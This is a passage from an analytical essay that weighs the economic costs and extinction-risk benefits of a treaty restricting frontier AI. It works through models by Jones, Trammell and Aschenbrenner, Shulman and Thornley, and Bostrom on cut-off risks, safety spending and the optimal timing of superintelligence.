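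Researchers would face closer supervision and, in some cases, prison. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it and punished disclosure with fines and imprisonment. They suggest that states might consider extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Governments could also use incentives, as they did after the Cold War, when an international centre helped keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills.

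The ban would also affect permitted uses of AI. It covers the design of more efficient AI chips, because such chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide. Companies running existing models would therefore lose the electricity savings from better chips. Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI. That may be optimistic, since scientists who are unsure what the law forbids will probably avoid some legal research too.

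Their main reply is that an unrestricted race would concentrate power more, although that danger arises mainly if someone can control a superintelligence. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls could limit abuse. Existing surveillance shows that such powers are feasible, but it gives little reassurance about how governments would use them.

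Restricting research is easier to justify when the alternative is a treaty that limits only hardware. If algorithms kept improving at the present rate, such a treaty would soon have to cover ordinary computers or become ineffective. Supervising several thousand specialists would be seriously intrusive, but much less so than monitoring everyone's home computers.

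## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Even a perfectly enforced treaty would do more harm than good if the growth it prevented were worth more than the risk it removed. Growth is measured in dollars and extinction in lives, so comparing them requires a common measure. Economists use welfare, the total value of people's lives now and in the future, which depends on how much people consume and how long they live. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who expects "weak links" to slow AI's effect on growth, made this comparison in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). A journal published a version the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

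### A choice between two futures

In Jones's model, society chooses once. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year. With AI it grows by 10 percent a year, but there is a probability δ that every human dies as soon as society adopts the technology. If extinction counts as zero welfare, society should adopt AI when:

(1 − δ) × welfare with AI ≥ welfare without AI

The highest risk worth taking, δ*, makes the two sides equal:

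δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

If AI would make the future 25 percent better, for example, the ratio is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and society should accept an extinction risk of up to 20 percent.

Jones's welfare calculation starts with the value of being alive. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left and a $10 million value of a statistical life values each year at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones also gives each future year 2 percent less weight than the year before. Half of that reduction is discounting, after allowing for births, and half reflects the 1 percent of people who die each year.

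### How quickly does extra consumption lose value?

The highest extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth depends most on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if the coefficient is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

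A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit.

A coefficient of 2 puts a ceiling on how good a year of life can be. If today's consumption counts as 1, the welfare from one year is:

7 − 1 ÷ consumption

The welfare from a year of ordinary American life is therefore 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5 and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, but no amount of wealth raises it above 7, which is only a sixth higher than today.

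Adding up all future years, with 2 percent less weight each year, gives:

Without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The cut-off is 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 percent. Jones also calculates the cut-off for a "singularity", in which AI provides unlimited consumption immediately, and for AI that halves the death rate.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
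|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With logarithmic utility, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists often use a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1, the value for logarithmic utility.

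The median researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. If all of that were extinction, a society with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would accept AI for the sake of growth, and one with a coefficient of 2 would refuse it. At 1.5, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of 10.3 percent, so the society would be almost indifferent. Two governments could therefore agree about the danger and the growth but disagree about a treaty because one is more risk-averse.

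Disagreement about very fast growth matters much less. With a coefficient of 2, the cut-off is 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, 5.8 percent for Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, and 6.3 percent for 30 percent. Slower growth changes the cut-off more. It would be only 1.5 percent if AI permanently added 1 percentage point to growth, and 0.13 percent if AI permanently added Acemoglu's 0.07 points. The risk would probably be smaller too, because an AI with so little effect on the economy would be less able to kill everyone. Jones also says that the AI that could raise living standards most is the AI most likely to pose an existential risk.

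Poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. At a coefficient of 2, the cut-off rises from 4.9 percent for the average American to 10 percent for someone who consumes half as much. This assumes that poorer people's incomes would grow as fast as everyone else's, which is doubtful if AI lowers wages.

### Can economists measure the coefficient?

Economists usually infer the coefficient from choices such as how much people save or what they pay for insurance, but nobody has observed a society choosing between wealth and extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of utility functions as Jones. They warn that using these functions means assuming that people's willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later also determines humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They describe this as largely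 unexplored and advise caution with their own results.

The ceiling on welfare is an even larger assumption. The economist Philip Trammell has objected that new products can improve life in ways that extra money cannot. Even the richest person in the year 1000 could not buy an antibiotic. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 7.7 as soon as society adopted AI, the cut-off for 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 13.7 percent. People who expect AI to transform life, not just make existing goods cheaper, therefore have a coherent reason to accept more risk than Jones's figures suggest.

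In the summary of a revised version from April 2026, Growiec and Prettner nevertheless argue that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and that current efforts are insufficient. That supports spending more to reduce the risk, which a government could do with or without a treaty.

### Why longer lives raise the cut-off

If AI also halved the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, average life expectancy in Jones's model would double from 100 to 200 years. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for 10 percent growth would then rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. The increase is so large because the welfare gained from extra consumption has a ceiling, while doubling a person's lifespan doubles their number of good years.

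Most of the jump follows from the death rate alone. Suppose everyone is already so rich that more consumption adds nothing. Lowering the death rate reduces the total rate at which the future loses weight from 2 to 1.5 percent a year, so the cut-off is:

1 − 1.5 ÷ 2 = 25 percent

If AI cut the death rate by just a tenth, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for 10 percent growth would roughly double, from 4.9 to 9.7 percent. AI with a 10 percent risk of extinction would then be nearly worth adopting.

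However, Jones credits AI with the whole reduction in deaths. If doctors would have achieved the same reduction without advanced AI, people would live longer in both futures, and the cut-off would fall back to 4.3 percent. Advanced AI would probably account for only part of the reduction. MIRI's draft treaty would keep specialised research on drugs and diagnosis legal, so only medical progress that requires frontier AI should count in favour of taking the risk.

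In this model, caring more about future generations means using a lower discount rate, which can lower or raise the cut-off depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no medical gains, a lower discount rate lowers the cut-off, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. With a coefficient of 2, reducing the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points lowers the cut-off from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 percent.

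The 91 percent depends on counting people who would not otherwise have existed. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and with little discounting the extra people eventually outweigh everything else. In a simpler example, he holds the number of births constant and doubles lifespans, which doubles the population. A planner who counts everyone equally and does not discount would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction for that doubling. Many people would reject the gamble, because a larger population in one possible future does not compensate anyone for dying in the other.

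Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. As he acknowledges, many people consider extinction worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Someone who shares that view should use a lower cut-off than any in the table.

### Growth without advanced AI

Under most treaties the economy would keep growing, so society would give up less by refusing AI. If there were no growth without AI, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 12.2 percent to get 10 percent growth. This assumes a coefficient of 2 and no medical gains. If the economy would grow by 2 percent without AI, the cut-off falls to 4.9 percent. If existing AI models kept growth at 3 percent during a ban on stronger ones, it would fall to 3.4 percent. A treaty that lets people use today's models is therefore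 easier to justify than Jones's figures imply.

Jones has another, simpler model, in which society can run AI for some years and then switch it off. Each year brings growth of 10 percent and a fixed chance of extinction, and consumption stays level afterwards. Society should continue until:

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

At a 1 percent yearly risk, the right-hand side is 10. Today a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and this value rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, it reaches 10 after 40 years of AI, when consumption is 55 times as high and society has taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below today's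 value of six, so society should never start.

Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay for the effective altruism community, changes the original model by assuming that the economy still grows 2 percent a year when the AI is off. With almost logarithmic utility and a 1 percent yearly extinction risk, this change cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the optimal time falls to zero.

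Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI would bring 30 percent growth. The pause increases the value of the future by 3.27 percent in the best case, but in most cases it reduces that value by around 0.4 percent. It helps only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent or society discounts the future little.

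In the model, a society with a higher coefficient gains less from making AI safer, even though it should care more about safety, because it would run the AI only briefly. By Jones's rule, a society with a coefficient of 2 would stop after about five years, having taken a risk of nearly 5 percent, so reducing the yearly risk by a tenth would lower the total risk by only about half a percentage point. This result assumes that people can switch the AI off. If they could not turn off a superintelligence once they had built it, the cautious society would face much more danger, and a pause beforehand would be worth more.

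Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause if waiting steadily reduces the danger. If each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about 10 percent, a five-year pause lowers it from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. He originally found that societies with higher coefficients should not pause at all. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind these results, and after the correction, pausing is the better choice in some cases where it originally was not.

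### Can faster growth make the world safer?

In Jones's model, refusing AI is completely safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, object in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that dangerous technologies already exist, so stagnation is also risky. They argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

The argument that faster growth can reduce extinction risk begins with state hazard, the danger that accrues with time. Suppose the world has to pass through 50 years of dangerous technology before it becomes safe, with a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, for a total risk of about 10 percent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the risk would be about 5 percent. If progress stopped partway through, the yearly danger would continue forever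 and catastrophe would eventually be certain. In a more detailed version from December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This works only if the world eventually becomes safe. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls towards zero, one is eventually certain however fast the economy grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth can make the world safer, because richer people have less use for extra consumption and more to lose. Risk would then rise and later fall as countries develop, as some kinds of pollution have.

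In their model, the yearly danger rises with technology but falls when society gives up some consumption. Suppose, as one case of the model, that danger is proportional to:

technology × (share of possible consumption that society allows itself)²

If technology doubles and society changes nothing, the danger doubles. If society instead consumes only half of what it could, its consumption stays the same and the danger halves, since 2 × ½² = ½. Better technology can therefore make people safer even when every invention is dangerous, if governments spend the extra wealth on protection.

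The argument is harder to make for step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance. If every new AI model carries the same risk however quickly developers reach it, faster growth does not change the total step hazard, but if rushing makes each advance more dangerous, faster growth increases it. According to the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), which quotes the newest version of the paper, the safest growth rate may then be finite but stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

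A positive rate can still be much slower than today's. Suppose that at the present speed, state hazard adds 1 percentage point of risk and step hazard adds 9, and that the danger of each advance is proportional to the speed of development. At a third of the speed, both hazards would add 3 points, for a total of 6 instead of 10. Slowing further would raise the total again. If the present figures were reversed, with 9 points from state hazard and 1 from step hazard, tripling the speed would be safest. Supporters of an AI treaty think that AI resembles the first case, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theory does not show that they are wrong.

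The answer also depends on whether safety measures keep pace with dangerous technology. The 2024 version assumes that an acceleration speeds up every technology equally, including vaccines and other defences. The paper shows that if safety measures improve on their own timetable, speeding up only the dangerous technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Extra time also helps only if safety researchers use it productively. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), nobody has measured how much protection a month of their research provides.

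Governments might also fail to spend their new wealth on safety. In the 2024 version, acceleration can still raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough. A race between countries is the most likely cause of such a failure, and greater wealth alone does not get countries out of a prisoner's dilemma.

Commentators have drawn stronger conclusions than the theory supports. 2PM argues that pausing only increases exposure to danger, and that caution should mean steering instead of braking. *AI acceleration*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But the theoretical result concerns technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens could reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. A treaty that restricts frontier AI and leaves other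 research alone would steer technology in a similar way, although it would also delay any protective inventions that need frontier AI.

The risk of catastrophe from staying at today's level of technology can take a long time to build up. If the yearly chance is 0.01 percent, the total risk over a thousand years is about 10 percent. A period of AI development with a 1 percent yearly chance would reach the same total in about ten years. A society that expected to make AI much safer within a few decades would lose little by waiting.

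### What a yes-or-no choice leaves out

Jones's cut-off compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it applies better to a permanent ban than to most treaties, which would delay AI and try to make it safer in the meantime. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered, and to apply calculations like his once the risk can't be lowered further.

His model also implies how much a delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose society waits some years, growing at 2 percent, and then adopts AI at whatever risk remains. The table assumes a coefficient of 2 and gives the remaining risk at which waiting is exactly as good as adopting AI immediately.

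| What AI offers | Risk if adopted now | Remaining risk at which a two-year delay breaks even | Remaining risk at which a ten-year delay breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 3% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 10% | 9.1% | 5.1% |

In both rows, the present risk is below Jones's cut-off, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. Delaying adoption can be better still if it reduces the risk enough. A two-year delay would have to remove only about a tenth of the risk, while a ten-year delay would have to remove nearly half. In the illustrative treaty, extra time halves a 10 percent risk, so a ten-year delay is only slightly better than adopting AI now.

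If AI's only benefit is faster growth and the current extinction risk is 10 percent, delaying AI is worthwhile even if the risk never falls, because society is better off without AI at that level of risk.

Waiting can also reveal how large the danger is. Suppose AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that research will show which. If AI offers only growth, society should refuse it today because the average risk of 10 percent is too high, but could adopt it later if it proved safe. If AI would also halve the death rate, even a 20 percent risk would be acceptable. Society would then go ahead whatever the research showed, so only work that made AI safer could justify the delay.

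## How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

Jones's cut-offs help a society decide whether to adopt AI at all. If AI is coming anyway, a government can ask how much to spend on making it less dangerous. The simplest estimate uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

American output is about $86,000 per person, so this amount is more than a year's output. It could be spread over 20 years at $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output.

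Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people at risk. Jones uses the example to show that people will make large sacrifices to avoid deaths, without claiming that 4 percent was the right amount.

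### Jones's spending model

In the model, society has one period, lasting ten years in the baseline, in which to spend money on safety. At the end, either everyone dies or the danger has passed. The best amount to spend satisfies:

spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. Average American consumption is $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. With a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is:

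0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Society should then spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on safety.

The full model's baseline makes the further assumptions that the risk of extinction is 1 percent if society spends nothing and that no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. Since the danger arrives after ten years, someone who is 40 today would lose 30 years of life instead of 40. With a little discounting, the rest of that person's life is worth about 120 years of consumption.

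With these inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The 15.8 percent baseline is the same in the January 2025 draft and the March version hosted by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones still said the simulation average was slightly more than 8 percent.

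These results conflict with the simple calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per American and, in the baseline, lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but spending against ten years of income, so it counts only one year of a ten-year cost. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. The recommendation of 15.8 percent would be correct for an initial risk of 10 percent, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey. The simulations use the same formula, so their 8.1 percent average is too high, and spending nothing should be best in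 more than a third of them.

Jones's broader conclusion, that society should spend far more than it does now, could still hold after this correction. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years would cost about $2,900 per American, so it would need to reduce the risk by only 0.03 percentage points to be worth the cost. Early spending might easily achieve that, since the best safety projects would get money first. But Jones has to guess how effective spending is, and under his baseline guess, even this amount isn't justified if the risk is 1 percent.

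### Can a value for small risks apply to extinction?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, where the change in the risk of death is often around 1 in 10,000. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size might not pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times as large, because each further payment is harder to afford. At the same rate, avoiding a 50 percent risk would be worth $5 million, which most people could never pay.

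The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also questions Jones's assumption that human extinction equals the death of all individuals.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why many people would disagree. Someone who cared only about their own life would treat both dangers alike, because they die either way. A parent who dies in an accident can still hope their children will live well, but extinction removes that hope. Wages in dangerous jobs show what people would pay to avoid an ordinary death, so they probably understate what a parent would pay to prevent extinction.

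However, the same paper finds that people who recognise a risk of extinction have more reason to favour the present over the future. If humanity had a 1 percent chance of dying out each year, a benefit due in 50 years would have only a 61 percent chance of reaching anyone. Investments that pay off slowly, including some safety research, would then be less attractive. This effect is small over the ten years in Jones's baseline but would matter for a halt that lasted decades.

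Actual government spending implies a much lower value of life. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at American efforts to deflect asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She estimates that a programme costing about $3 billion reduced each American's risk of death over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. The implied value of a life is:

$3 billion ÷ (340 million × 0.0012%) = about $0.75 million

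That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would give for a danger ten years away. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths it would cause, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians to spend more. The second explanation is more convincing, because Chevalier also cites a 2023 poll in which only 9 percent of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defence. The asteroid budget is therefore better evidence of what governments will pay than of what protection is worth to their citizens. Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI.

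*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites an older and even lower estimate, a 2004 calculation by the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. He valued each life at $50,000, so avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth $500 per person instead of $100,000. His value per life is far below the one implied by the extra pay Americans demand for taking risks at work, though it covers the whole world, where incomes are much lower than in the United States.

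Lashkari also raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a preference for avoiding dangers whose probabilities nobody knows. A government with this preference might act as if the worst plausible estimate were true. If experts' estimates of the risk ran from 0.1 to 10 percent, it would act on 10 percent and pay a great deal for safety. But nobody knows how likely a treaty is to collapse or start a war either. A consistently cautious government would assume the worst about those dangers too, so ambiguity aversion does not always favour a treaty.

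An AI takeover that left people alive would still be a catastrophe, but the method prices only deaths, so it covers only part of AI Impacts' 10 percent estimate. It also leaves out milder harms that Lashkari mentions, such as the concentration of political power and the loss of meaningful work. These omissions understate the value of safety.

### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent extinction, even if only people alive today count. They say governments don't need to appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as many advocates do.

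"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" projects that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It assumes that the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this would save 181,500 lives on average.

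Shulman and Thornley then choose figures that count against their own conclusion. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays everything immediately but that the benefit comes only after ten years, and they discount it by 7 percent a year:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

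The benefit still exceeds the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement. On their cautious figures, the package's costs would exceed its benefits if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

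They also say little about restricting AI. Most of the $400 billion would go to protection against pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. They oppose policies that place heavy burdens on people today for tiny reductions in extinction risk, such as very cautious regulation that deprives people of cures for diseases and better consumer goods, because voters would reject them. A treaty that gave up a large part of economic growth could be such a policy. Their method would support it only if it reduced risk enough to justify the loss to people alive now.

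### How much risk must a treaty remove?

Jones asks how much money to spend on safety, but the main cost of a treaty is lost growth. Lashkari notes that the two are hard to separate because most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. He thinks this won't happen because AI is worth too much. Jones listed slowing down as a possible strategy in slides from August 2025, but he didn't estimate its cost.

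His value of life can still be used to price a treaty, without the spending formula. If the rest of a person's life is worth 120 years of consumption, each percentage point of extinction risk is worth 1.2 years. A treaty breaks even when:

risk removed = share of consumption lost × years of loss ÷ 120

Suppose a treaty costs 2 percent of consumption for ten years, roughly the loss from a two-year delay if AI would add 1 point to annual growth:

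2% × 10 ÷ 120 = 0.17 percentage points

In dollars, each American gives up $1,120 a year, or $11,200 in total. If AI would add 8 points to annual growth, the same delay costs about 14 percent:

14% × 10 ÷ 120 = 1.2 percentage points

A treaty that cost the United States 2 percent of its output for ten years would cost about $6.2 trillion. Using Shulman and Thornley's higher value of life, $11.8 million, and a 3 percent discount rate, the treaty would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points to be worth that much.

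The thresholds change in proportion to the value of life. The table compares three values: Jones's, the one Chevalier infers from asteroid defence, and one that includes future people. To include future people, Jones adds a single generation as large as the present one, which triples the value at stake.

| Consumption lost each year for ten years | Risk to remove, Jones's value | Risk to remove, asteroid value | Risk to remove, one future generation included |
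|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.17 points | 1.7 points | 0.06 points |
| 14% | 1.2 points | 12 points | 0.4 points |

The illustrative treaty, which removes 3 percentage points of risk, is worth a loss of either 2 percent or 14 percent at Jones's value. At the asteroid value, it is worth only the 2 percent loss. A government that used Posner's $50,000 would reject the treaty in both cases.

The initial probability of catastrophe matters just as much. Someone who puts it at 1 percent instead of 10 would expect the same treaty to reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points. That justifies giving up 2 percent of consumption for ten years, but not 14 percent. At an initial probability of 0.1 percent, the treaty reduces the risk by 0.03 points, which justifies giving up only 0.36 percent of consumption. The case for a treaty is therefore weakest for someone who expects AI to bring very rapid growth and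 almost no danger. Someone who expects little growth and little danger might still accept a treaty, because it would cost them little.

These comparisons assume that a two-year delay is enough to remove the risk. If safety researchers needed ten years, the losses at the end of the delay would be about 9 percent if AI added 1 point to growth and 53 percent if it added 8. Ten years of such losses would raise the thresholds to roughly 0.75 and 4.4 points, not counting losses during the delay. The illustrative treaty would still be worthwhile in the first case but probably not in the second.

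The formula is a first approximation because it treats every dollar as equally valuable. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, losing 14 percent of today's consumption reduces welfare about as much as losing 16 percent would if every dollar mattered equally, which raises the threshold from 1.2 to 1.4 points. But AI that added 8 points to growth would also make people much richer, and with the same coefficient, losing a given percentage of consumption reduces welfare half as much for someone twice as rich. For large losses, this second effect could easily outweigh the first.

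By contrast, Growiec and Prettner's earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, finds that people should be willing to give up at least 70 percent of their consumption every year to eliminate an immediate 10 percent risk of extinction. The calculation assumes that people will prosper indefinitely if they avoid extinction. The paper's results support a far more expensive treaty than any considered here, but only if the treaty eliminates the whole risk and people value great wealth in the way the paper assumes.

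### What the break-even calculation leaves out

The calculation covers only ten years, but the losses could last longer. If the delayed economy never caught up, people would keep losing 2 or 14 percent of their consumption each year. Counting 25 years of losses, without discounting, would raise the thresholds to about 0.4 and 2.9 points.

Delays to medical progress could matter more than lost consumption. If a year of life is valued at $250,000, it is worth about four and a half years of average consumption. If a treaty delayed medical progress enough to shorten the average life by one month, it would have to reduce the risk by another 0.3 percentage points to make up for that loss alone, nearly twice the reduction needed to offset a 2 percent loss of consumption. How much a treaty would delay medical progress is therefore one of the most important unknowns.

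Military losses are missing too. If citizens consider domination by a rival half as bad as death, and a restriction makes domination 1 percentage point more likely, the restriction must reduce extinction risk by an extra 0.5 percentage points to break even. A unilateral pause is more likely than a mutual treaty to increase the risk of domination.

Finally, each government may count only the benefits to its own citizens, although a lower risk of extinction protects everyone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would reduce global risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, this reduction is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would not pay for the programme alone. A group of countries that shared the cost would find it worthwhile.

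Sharing the cost is difficult because a country that refuses to pay still benefits from the lower risk. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defence, and Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse with AI. If rich countries slowed their own AI development, poorer ones that needed growth more urgently might speed up and undo some of the safety gain. The break-even figures assume that the risk falls by the stated amount. If other countries sped up, the ones that held back would get a smaller reduction for the same loss.

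## Would delay cost more lives than it saves?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, some people would die because a treaty delayed it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make AI risk a serious subject, examines the implications in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

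People who fear superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by refusing to play. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the patient will die of the disease without it. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may be wise, though each month of waiting carries some risk of a fatal heart attack.

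### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom's simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. A launch that might kill everyone immediately still raises life expectancy if:

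(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

Since 40 years is 2.9 percent of 1,400, the launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97.1 percent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent. Longer lives raise Jones's cut-off for the same reason, though by less. The 97.1 percent figure is only the break-even point for average life expectancy, and it leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that high.

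### Waiting for safer AI

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save enough people to make up for those deaths. This happens when:

risk at launch = (death rate before − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before + rate of safety progress)

The death rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, which is 0.105 as a continuous rate, the result is:

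(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) = 19 percent

In the model, someone who puts today's risk at 50 percent should therefore wait 9.4 years, until it has fallen to 19 percent. If research halved the risk every year, 3.9 years would be enough. If research lowered it by only 1 percent a year, launching immediately would be best, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay.

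The median answer in AI Impacts' survey, 10 percent, is already below the launch risk of 19 percent, so the model again gives no reason to wait. But this result depends on Bostrom's unrealistic assumption that 2.5 percent of people die each year, whatever their age. The real rate is about 0.75 percent, or 62 million out of 8.3 billion, because most people alive today are far from old age. With that rate, the formula gives a launch risk of 6 percent, and someone who starts from 10 percent should wait nearly five years.

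Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 83 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in 16 months. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from ordinary causes, delaying it would save lives overall if each year of delay reduced the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year treaty that halved a 10 percent risk would prevent 415 million expected deaths, but 620 million people would die while it lasted. If a treaty could halve the risk in two years, it would prevent the same number of expected deaths, and 124 million people would die during the delay.

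### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements, starting with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and an expected 40 years is worth about 18, so the tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 to 44 percent.

Next he assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes people more willing to take the risk.

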